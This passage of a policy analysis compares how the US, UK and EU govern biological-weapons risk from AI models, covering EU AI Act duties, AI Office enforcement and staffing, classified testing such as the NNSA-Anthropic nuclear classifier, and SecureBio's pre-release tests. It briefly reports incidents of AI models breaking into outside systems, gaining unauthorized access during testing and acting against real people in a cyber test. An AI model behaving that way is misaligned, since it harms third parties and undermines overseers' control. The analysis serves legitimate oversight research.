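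Recital 110 attributes its list of dangers to "international approaches". Its passage on CBRN follows, almost word for word, a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries published on October 30, 2023, the day President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The EU takes part in the G7, and its negotiators finished negotiating the AI Act less than six weeks later. The matching wording is unusually direct evidence that the EU took the CBRN category from a text it shared with the US and the UK. European biodefense officials may have contributed to that text, but the EU could copy it without having its own biodefense agency.

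The 10²⁵ threshold is poorly suited to biology. The biological model Evo 2 used less than a quarter of the calculations that trigger the EU's presumption. The Commission can designate a smaller model because of its capabilities, but only if it counts as general-purpose. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission judges that status mainly by how much computation was used in training and whether the model can generate language, images or video. Most protein models cannot generate any of these, which makes it harder to argue, as Qureshi and colleagues do for ESM3, that such a model should be subject to the Act's heaviest duties.

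For chatbots, the threshold may soon cover too many models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to five to 15 companies. Their statement, which appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or also consider measures of capability.

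### One model under the code

The code lists CBRN risk alongside loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. Its definition of CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks. It includes the risk that a model lets more people attempt something dangerous and the risk that it increases the damage they could do.

Suppose a company that has signed the code trains a new chatbot with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. It must notify the Commission and have a written safety framework at least two weeks before it releases the model. It then goes through four stages.

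First, the company must identify systemic risks, including CBRN risks. It writes scenarios for how harm might happen, which might involve a malicious user with little training or a small, well-meaning laboratory that follows bad advice.

In the next step, analysis, the company collects evidence that doesn't depend on its model, such as research papers and records of past incidents, and then tests the model. The code's examples of tests include written questions, human uplift studies and "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which stand in for tests based on state secrets. Testers should be at least as good at getting answers out of the model as the attackers in the scenarios, and should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The code suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations.

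Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too. The company can skip this step if it searched properly and found nobody suitable, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The company then estimates how likely harm is and how severe it would be, using either a number or a word such as "moderate".

In the third stage, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For CBRN it must set measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It might, for example, set that level at 20 percentage points of uplift on a harmless laboratory task. In its study, 30% of 200 people succeed with the internet alone and 42% of another 200 succeed with the model, an uplift of 12 points. That is below the level, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21 points, so the true uplift could exceed 20 points. The code requires a safety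 margin for such uncertainty, and a cautious company would act as if the model had reached the level.

The last stage is mitigation. If the risk is not acceptable, the company has to withhold the model or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It could remove hazardous material from the training data, filter the model's answers, or give access only to users it has vetted. It also has to check that the safeguards still work when people try to get around them.

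By the time the model goes on sale, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The report includes the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

The company can release the model without approval from an EU official. It sets the risk threshold, chooses the safety margin and decides whether the model has passed, and the AI Office can challenge those decisions afterward. This arrangement is defensible because the company knows its model best and a small regulator could not license every new version in time. But a company under commercial pressure might set the threshold just above what its model can do.

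The code also allows national security laws to limit what the EU learns. Companies must give the AI Office their reports without redactions "unless they are required by national security laws". If an American agency tested a model against classified information about weapons, American law could oblige the developer to remove the results from the European report. The EU would still have the legal power to restrict the model but might lack the best evidence for doing so.

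The code's incident rules have a different gap. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, a death within ten days, and serious harm to someone's health within 15. If the company detects and stops an attempt to make a weapon, the attempt would usually be a "near miss", which has no reporting deadline of its own. The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which nobody is known to have come to harm, would probably be near misses. A near miss can oblige a company to update its report on the model, but the code sets no fixed deadline for that either.

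### Enforcement since August 2026

To enforce the AI Act, the AI Office can first ask for documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are inadequate or it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require a company to correct a problem, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 provides for fines.

A procedural regulation, in force since August 10, makes these powers more concrete. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the text. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can ask for the same access as the company's own employees and have the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the test. The Commission can appoint outside experts, after considering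 any contract they had with an AI company in the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, reminded companies in September that the Commission could "even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But recalling a model because of biological risk would require evidence strong enough to survive a court challenge, and the office would need staff who could produce it.

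Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ. The European Commission puts the total at more than 125. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). She gave that answer before the enforcement powers began in August. In late July Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Three days later an Associated Press story carried by Fortune reported "an additional 38 people" (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

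The three smaller figures probably all describe the safety unit and differ in their date or in whether they include vacancies and temporary staff. If the 38 were additional, the unit would have roughly doubled and the office would have had close to 180 people, which none of the other figures supports. A fair estimate is about 40 safety staff in an office of 125 to 140.

That is well below what several people close to the law have asked for. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. They blamed the shortfall on slow recruitment as well as money, and cited Britain's institute, which pays more and has its own headhunters, as the model to follow. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

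The safety unit appears better prepared to investigate a hack than a biological threat. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of its staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", but she did not mention biology. Some of them may well know the subject, and the outside consortium should help.

So far the office has mainly dealt with hacks. Its first formal requests, on August 24, were broad, and Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Those duties include biological risk, so some of the answers may cover it. The office then turned to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing.

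Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In October Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. By late November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

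Neither incident involved biology, and no published account of the requests mentions it. The European Commission's scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise on the Act, also held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control, monitoring and AI that improves itself. CBRN came first when the Commission listed systemic risks at the end of July, but the office's early enforcement has responded to events. That is reasonable for a small regulator, since the hacks actually happened, but it means nobody has yet seen how the EU would enforce the law against a biological risk.

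*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or January. On December 4 the Commission was still assessing their replies. The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which makes some lawyers doubt that the Act covers either incident. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk.

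The outcome will matter for biological risk because a developer may work for months with an unreleased model that has no safeguards, and employees or contractors could misuse it or thieves could steal it. The code commits signatories to managing such risks throughout a model's development, but it is voluntary. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office will have less power to punish failures before release than it has over products already on sale.

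### Reports that regulators cannot compare

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, argues that the current rules leave companies too much freedom in how they test for biological risk and report the results. As a result, the AI Office has trouble comparing one company's findings with another's.

In a hypothetical case, one company finds that novices score 60% on a task with its model and 40% with the internet alone, and reports a 50% improvement. A second company compares its model with last year's, finds scores of 60% and 50%, and reports a 20% improvement. The first model sounds much more dangerous, although people did equally well with both. A regulator would need to know the baseline, the task and the kind of participants before drawing any conclusion.

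GovAI also finds that companies concentrate on the version of a model they offer to the public. Many run "trusted access" programs, which give approved users such as biologists a less restricted version. The risk differs there because the users are more skilled and the model refuses fewer requests. GovAI's third criticism is that regulators see little of how companies monitor biological warning signs or decide when to act on them.

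The paper makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- test the versions of models that companies offer through trusted access programs
- set up procedures to monitor biological risk after release, pass concerns up the company and report incidents
- report how well safeguards work against biological misuse, including under deliberate attack
- link each threshold of capability to a named response
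- report uplift in a standard format

The standard format looks the easiest to adopt and would fix the problem in the example. Linking thresholds to responses, which is close to what Panjabi proposed for the US government, would make it harder for a company to reach a threshold and then reinterpret it. Incident procedures with deadlines could close the gap for near misses.

Standard tests also have drawbacks. Developers can train models to do well on a test they know in advance, and a format designed for chatbots may work poorly for AI agents. The AI Office could reduce these problems by standardizing how companies report results while leaving them some freedom over the tests. Some of GovAI's recommendations would need new guidance from the office or a revised code. The chairs of the safety chapter suggested a review about every two years, so the first would be in mid-2027.

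Better reports would still be the companies' own accounts. In November, European organizations, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about test results and computing power. Verifying biological test results would mean repeating some of the tests, which takes specialists and, for bench work, laboratories.

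### The Biotech Act and CBRN plans

The EU's strongest rule on biological misuse may end up applying to DNA instead of AI. The Commission proposed the European Biotech Act in December 2025, mainly to help the biotechnology industry grow. The act would also require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences and make sure that customers have a legitimate need for them. Its biosecurity rules would also cover benchtop machines that make DNA. Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

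Like the AI Act, the proposal regulates what companies sell, so it would cover privately funded laboratories, which the new American policy on DNA screening leaves out. It would also be harder to reverse than the American policy. But national authorities would do much of the enforcement, and some are much better equipped than others, so a buyer could look for a supplier in the country with the weakest checks.

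The EU's plans for CBRN emergencies rely on national governments even more. The Commission adopted an action plan on CBRN security in 2017, and in 2025 it promised a new one as part of its Preparedness Union Strategy, which covers emergencies from floods to war. In July 2025 it published a strategy on medical countermeasures, meaning the vaccines, drugs and equipment needed in a health emergency, with CBRN threats among its priorities. These plans would help after an attack or accident, whether or not AI was involved. But Article 346 lets member states withhold what they know about who might attack and with what, so the EU may have to decide which treatments to stockpile without seeing the best intelligence.

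## Who can test with classified weapons expertise

Intelligence that member states withhold would also help people who test AI models. Testers don't need knowledge that governments restrict to check whether a model answers biology questions correctly, but they may need it to judge whether the answers would help someone build a weapon. The US, the UK and the EU have very different access to this knowledge.

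### What secret knowledge adds

Governments keep several kinds of relevant knowledge secret. Records of old weapons programs show what worked and what failed. Intelligence reports describe who is trying to acquire biological weapons and where they have got stuck. Defense agencies know which threats their own detectors and treatments would miss. Even a list of a government's main worries is sensitive, because an attacker could learn from it where to look.

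Classified weapons expertise can affect which questions testers ask, how they score the answers and what they conclude. Suppose Model A answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly and Model B answers 70. A cleared specialist knows that only ten of the questions concern problems that have actually stopped weapons programs, and sees that A missed all ten while B got them all right. An uncleared tester would call A more dangerous, but the specialist would choose B. Publishing the scoring would reveal which ten questions matter, so outsiders have to take the specialist's ranking on trust.

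To run such a test, a government needs three things:

- cleared people who know the secrets
- secure computers that protect both the government's questions and the company's model
- legal authority to tell the company what the test found

Testing a model with classified weapons expertise requires weapons scientists, computers approved for secret material, and a way to tell the developer the results. Each is of little use without the others. A weapons scientist can't type a classified question into an ordinary chatbot, because the secret would then be stored on the company's servers. An agency with the right people and computers may still be unable to tell a developer which answers were dangerous, so the developer has to fix a fault without being told what it is.

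### Nuclear secrets and published biology

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing or making nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" as soon as it exists, without any official deciding to classify it. The government has claimed that this covers even information a private citizen works out from public sources. It sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled the question. It is therefore unclear whether a company can legally test its own chatbot for nuclear weapons knowledge, and its staff may not be able to tell whether the chatbot's answers are correct.

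Biology has no equivalent law. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and its rules exempt basic research that has no clear link to national security. The Department of Health and Human Services could not classify information on its own authority until December 2001. Biologists publish most of what they find, including some work that alarms security officials. In late 2011 a federal advisory board asked two journals to omit details from papers on the spread of bird flu between mammals. The board relented after seeing revised versions, and both papers came out in 2012.

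Unlike most experts on nuclear weapons design, most experts on viruses don't work for governments. Some biological knowledge is still secret, particularly knowledge of weapons programs and weaknesses in defenses, but the general science that a chatbot might explain to a novice is in journals and textbooks.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons, has shown how a government can test a model against classified information. It began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business, and believed the testing was the first time a leading model had run in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose the results.

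Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a safeguard that came out of a year of testing. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level it could share with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' conversations, so it generated hundreds of artificial ones, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic by August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

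The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in the test and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were right. Since every error was a missed weapons query, nearly three-quarters of the test examples must have been about weapons. The share in real traffic is far smaller. If 100 in a million conversations were about building a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95 of them at the same detection rate. If it also wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, which a test with a few hundred examples could easily miss, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. In practice, it did flag some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic cleared these by reviewing groups of flagged conversations together.

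A biological version would probably have more trouble with false alarms, because many more people have innocent reasons to ask about viruses than about bomb design. It would also be harder to choose an agency to write the list. The NNSA is the obvious choice for nuclear weapons, but American expertise on biological weapons is spread across several departments. But a company can hire virologists to write much of a biological list without asking any agency.

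The nuclear partnership also depended on political goodwill. By early March 2026, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The department's statement confirmed a review but did not say that testing of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks had stopped.

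### How each government finds its experts

CAISI, the US testing center, gets its weapons expertise from other agencies through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group in November 2024, with first members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Members lend expertise and equipment, help develop tests, and carry out joint risk assessments in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security.

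CAISI's agreements with developers allow tests in classified settings, so these experts can use what they know. But the announcement doesn't show how many of them work on biological weapons. It lists only the cybersecurity agency from Homeland Security, although the department also has a biodefense laboratory and had an office for countering weapons of mass destruction. NIH, which mainly funds and carries out medical research, represented the health department. PNNL, one of the ten energy laboratories, sent an applied psychologist and the head of its generative AI program (PNNL, 2024). They may be very good at testing AI models, and they can call on colleagues who know about weapons. Still, the publicly known members look more like AI testers than biodefense specialists.

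The UK's AI Security Institute recruits people who don't yet have security clearance and sponsors their applications for it. Its recruitment notice for the biological models post makes the job conditional on Security Check clearance and also requires Developed Vetting, a more intrusive process for people who need regular access to top secret material. Candidates should normally have lived in the UK for five years for Security Check clearance and about ten for Developed Vetting. They also state on the application form whether they are citizens of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance.

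Vetting lets machine learning researchers discuss secrets directly with intelligence officers. Some of the institute's employees came from intelligence agencies, according to The New York Times. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* reports that when the government renamed the institute in 2025, it also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. This gives the biology team a formal link to Porton Down. But the ten-year residency rule for vetting excludes many of the world's best AI researchers, who often move between countries, and the team already struggles to match company salaries.

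Even the British have had trouble with secure computers, which have to contain the AI model being tested as well as keep spies out. After AI agents took action against real people during one of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the institute paused the riskiest of those tests and promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it could resume most of its work by October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

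The EU buys its expertise under a three-year contract with a consortium led by FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names two partners, SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modeling. Of the three subcontractors, GovAI will work on how attacks might happen, Nemesys Insights specializes in CBRN threats, and Equistamp builds tests. The consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office, write scenarios and risk thresholds, test leading models, and brief the Commission on new developments.

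SecureBio will supply existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones to fill gaps. It will also measure how human experts perform, so that the AI Office can compare models' scores with theirs. CAISI had already hired SecureBio for similar work.

Neither announcement mentions clearance or classified material. FAR.AI and SecureBio are both American nonprofits, which would complicate any secret work for the Commission. The Commission has its own rules for classified documents, but national authorities vet the people who see the more sensitive ones. The government that supplies a secret also controls who else may have it, so an American biologist who once held a US clearance could not use secrets learned under it in a European test without US permission.

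| Need | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared people | Experts from more than ten agencies, through TRAINS | Vetted institute staff, with access to defense and intelligence colleagues | Contractors with open expertise; cleared specialists mostly work for member states |
| Secure computers | Company agreements allow testing in classified settings | A test environment that the institute recently strengthened | Legal power to demand access to models, but no publicly known classified test site |
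| Authority to share results | Agencies can write a shareable version of a secret, as the NNSA did | The institute can advise companies within the limits of secrecy law and contracts | The AI Office can order changes but needs consent to pass on another government's secrets |

### What the US and UK share

The American and British institutes agreed to work together in April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they planned a common approach to evaluation, at least one joint test of a publicly available model, and possible staff exchanges. They also planned to share information across all their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Contracts matter because a company can give one institute access on terms that stop that institute from telling the other what it found.

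The institutes went further than the agreement required. In late 2024 they published reports on joint pre-release tests of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both reports covered biology. The published biology results came largely from LAB-Bench, a public set of research questions. If the institutes also compared results from secret tests, they did not publish them.

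In September 2025, the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, which promised more cooperation between the renamed institutes, including on understanding the most advanced models and exchanging staff. The memorandum creates no legal obligations, and its start depends on progress with a wider economic deal.

A year later, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of US organizations, not to the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists the other models affected as Claude Opus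 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and its stated aim was to secure American computer systems first. Biology was apparently not the reason, but the institute can't test a model for biological risk without access to it. The administration had reversed its decision by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Vetted staff and a long intelligence partnership hadn't protected British access from a policy change in Washington, although they may have helped to restore it.

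The EU appears to receive much less. *Looking Ahead*, a March 2025 policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, notes that the AI Office had dealt with the American institute mainly through "technical dialogues" and an international network of testing bodies. At that point the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. The brief recommends that the British and European bodies share methods and agree on how to report results, but keep the most sensitive tests separate, because every extra organization with access to a secret could leak it. It also suggests that British work on CBRN tests could be useful to the AI Office and to companies that have to comply with the AI Act.

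The AI Office takes part in unclassified joint work. It was one of three members of the international network that ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents for a joint exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But no published agreement seems to give it the results of American or British tests that rely on classified weapons knowledge.

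The law doesn't forbid it. The EU has had an agreement with the US on protecting classified information since 2007, and reached one with the UK in 2020. Trust and politics are bigger obstacles. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) blames unpredictable American policy, European countries' positions on China and Washington's reluctance to adjust its priorities to suit Europe. Britain found a partner more easily in Australia. In May 2026 the two countries agreed to share information on AI capabilities and risks, while Australia's own institute was still being set up, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026).

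### Are the EU's tests weaker without clearance?

Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, argues in CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* that the EU is left out of important decisions because it lacks secure testing. She says Europe has legal authority but not the facilities that companies and security agencies would trust with a sensitive model. She wants a secure test center and a classified route through the AI Act, so that a developer could submit a dangerous model without disclosing it widely. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the knowledge needed for national security testing as "uniquely held" by bodies such as CAISI and the British institute, and by the agencies they work with.

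Ilves is writing mainly about Anthropic's Mythos and cyberattacks, where secrecy matters more. A newly discovered software flaw is dangerous because few people know about it. Even there, the exclusion was not complete. According to Pisonero Hernández, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos.

Microsoft's claim is too strong for biology. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit with no government powers, access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, three weeks before the model's public release. SecureBio sent preliminary findings within four days and a final report on November 13. It told OpenAI about a weakness it had found in the safeguards of one early version, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version before the release. In December, SecureBio published its findings and explained how it did the work in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio will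 also write tests for the AI Office.

SecureBio relies on open expertise but keeps the questions in its virology test private, partly because developers could train models on them. People who need to check the test can sign a confidentiality agreement, while a scientist who wants to check a classified test needs a government's permission. Independent biologists therefore have a way to challenge SecureBio's methods that they lack with the NNSA's.

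Errors in secret tests can last for years. The American nuclear planners whom Lynn Eden studied kept leaving fire damage out of their calculations, and because the work was classified, few outsiders could object. A secret biological test could have a similar gap, for example if it relied too heavily on the methods of Cold War weapons programs and left out what an amateur with a modern chatbot would try.

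Secret evidence is also less useful to a regulator than to an adviser. The British institute can warn a minister or a company privately. If the AI Office restricts a model, the developer can challenge the decision in court, where the office has to justify it. In the *Kadi* case on terrorist sanctions, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that when an authority refuses to show judges its evidence, they must decide on what they have been shown. Classified test results would therefore be a poor basis for a recall if a foreign government refused to release them.

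The lack of clearance probably does hurt the EU when it decides how much capability is too much. The FAR.AI consortium must write scenarios and set thresholds, which requires judging who might attack and what is holding them back. Suppose a model greatly helps people with two years of university biology but does little for anyone else. That result is an emergency if intelligence agencies know of several such people trying to make a weapon, but only a reason to watch carefully if they know of none. The consortium can't learn from published science which is the case.

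The EU could get some of this help without receiving the secrets. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use without knowing all the information behind it. A member state's defense laboratory could do the same for the AI Office, perhaps by reviewing the consortium's thresholds and saying which are too high. The office would have to trust the laboratory's judgment, but it could still publish the thresholds and let others test against them.

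Governments could also measure how much cleared experts add to testing. The British institute could have a cleared panel and an uncleared panel rate the danger of the same AI answers, then publish how often the panels agreed without revealing the questions or the reasons for the ratings. Close agreement would suggest that experts without clearance can do most of the rating, while frequent disagreement would give the EU a strong reason to ask its member states for cleared biologists.

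## Whether readiness predicts prominence

Access to weapons expertise follows readiness closely, but policy prominence does so much less, and on one of the four measures the order is nearly reversed.

The table shows each government's scores in December 2026 on the 0 to 3 scale, counting only policy on AI models. A relative score is biology's score minus the average score for cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation.

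| Measure | US | UK | EU | Order | Match with readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness in 2022 | Highest | Middle | Lowest | US, UK, EU | |
| Words | 3 | 3 | 3 | Tie | None |
| Organization | 2 | 2 | 1 | US and UK, then EU | Partial |
| Money | 2 (contract from a government that gives CAISI $10 million a year) | 1 to 3 (institute with about eight times CAISI's budget) | 2 (one lot of a €9 million tender) | Unclear | Unclear |
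| Binding force | 1 | 1 | 3 | EU, then US and UK | Nearly reversed |
| Organization, relative | +0.7 | +0.3 | 0 | US, UK, EU | Full, by small margins |
| Binding force, relative | About 0 | About 0 | 0 | Tie | None |

On organization, CAISI and the UK institute each have a chemical and biological team, while the EU's safety unit handles biology among other duties. Counting the Cabinet Office minister responsible for biological security would raise the UK's score to 3 and put it ahead of the US. The UK's score for money is a range because the government doesn't publish how much of the institute's budget goes to biology.

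The legibility explanation predicts how prominent biology will be relative to the other risks, and the organization scores put the US, UK and EU in the predicted order. The US scores 2 for biology, 3 for cyberattack (the national cyber director helps run CAISI), 1 for loss of control and 0 for manipulation. The UK scores 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the EU scores 1 for each. Biology's score is therefore above the average of the other three by two-thirds of a point in the US and one-third in the UK, and equal to it in the EU. But these scores are judgment calls, and if one American office turned out to handle manipulation among other duties, the US and the UK would be level. The scoring rule also requires a full point's lead on two measures other than words, and the largest gap here is two-thirds of a point on one measure.

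If rules on synthetic DNA count as readiness, laws against hacking must count too, and the US has had those since the 1980s. A defender of the readiness explanation might want to count the DNA rules because, once the new American policy takes full effect, biology will have a binding federal rule that loss of control lacks.

### How little three cases can prove

A full match on one measure could easily be luck, because it would happen one time in six if all six possible orders were equally likely. The EU's last place is also the only position that the readiness figures establish with much confidence. Two of the six orders put the EU last, so that match alone would happen by chance one time in three.

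Trying several measures makes a lucky match more likely. With four unrelated measures, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. Adding a fourth government would reduce the chance of a perfect match on any one measure from 1 in 6 to 1 in 24, or about 4%, because four governments can be ranked in 24 orders.

The governments didn't decide separately, although all of this assumes they did. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the list of promises that AI companies made that July, covers ways that models might lower barriers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published three months later, has the same phrase without the comma after "design". The AI Act repeats the phrase in the European Commission's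 *Recital 110*, also without the comma. People who had identified the danger independently are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

The recital also includes a warning about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. The recital therefore combines a list that began in Washington with wording from a British summit. If the EU's wording is largely copied, the measure has at most two independent cases, the US and the UK. Two governments can be ranked in only two orders, so their rankings on readiness and prominence would match half the time by chance.

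### Three states without weapons laboratories

California, New York and Illinois have public health laboratories and emergency agencies, but none runs anything like Porton Down or Fort Detrick. All three have still passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to address the risk of biological weapons.

The laws share a definition of "catastrophic risk", under which a model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One of the three routes to such harm is "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon, in the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat that clause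 word for word. The other two routes are a model committing crimes such as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

| Law | Where biological weapons appear | Who receives companies' reports | Binding force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Shared clause, plus "biological attacks" in the legislature's findings | Office of Emergency Services | 3 |
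| New York RAISE Act | Shared clause; the findings mention only "catastrophic risks" | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 2, rising to 3 in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Shared clause; no findings | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 2, rising to 3 in January 2027 |

These scores count against any version of the legibility explanation in which a government needs its own biodefense establishment before it will bind companies. California had none and reached 3, while the federal government, with the largest in the world, is still at 1 on AI models. But federal inaction can prompt states to act. Illinois legislators gave it as their reason for going ahead, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

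The case for biology came from AI companies and an expert working group, again not from state biodefense officials. WTTW News reports that three leading AI companies' own evaluations found that their models could give meaningful help with a biological weapon. California's governor turned to the working group, led by two computer scientists and a legal scholar, after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the group's finding that evidence had grown for both CBRN risks and loss of control.

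Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "core regulatory template" shared by all three states, so they should not count as three new cases. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's, and the compromise used much of California's wording.

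Even the earlier version of New York's bill probably drew on California's legislation. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes that version, which aimed to prevent "critical harm" to 100 or more people, and "critical harm" was also the central term of California's vetoed SB 1047. The earlier bill already listed CBRN weapons, however, which is some evidence that New York addressed them independently. The three laws therefore count as perhaps one and a half independent cases.

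The laws also require less of the states than the scores suggest. Companies assess their own models, set their own thresholds and publish a framework that they must then follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 doesn't require companies to mitigate the risks they find. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, but the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not the model's capabilities in virology.

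The states therefore come close to the hypothetical state with no biodefense agency, and the evidence from them is mixed. They wrote binding rules on biological weapons, which counts against the explanation. But they set up no biological testing of their own, which is what the explanation predicts an unready government will struggle to do. The laws also don't cover specialized biological models, because they apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

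### When each government first mentioned the risk

If biodefense agencies had discovered the risk independently, the best-equipped government should have noticed it first and the others some time later. The earliest clear official mentions appear below, although an obscure document could move any of these dates earlier.

| Government | Date | Document | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | March 2021 | Final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | An AI commission that Congress created |
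| UK | June 2023 | Biological Security Strategy | The government's biosecurity officials |
| EU | October 2023 | G7 code of conduct | The G7 countries, with the EU taking part |

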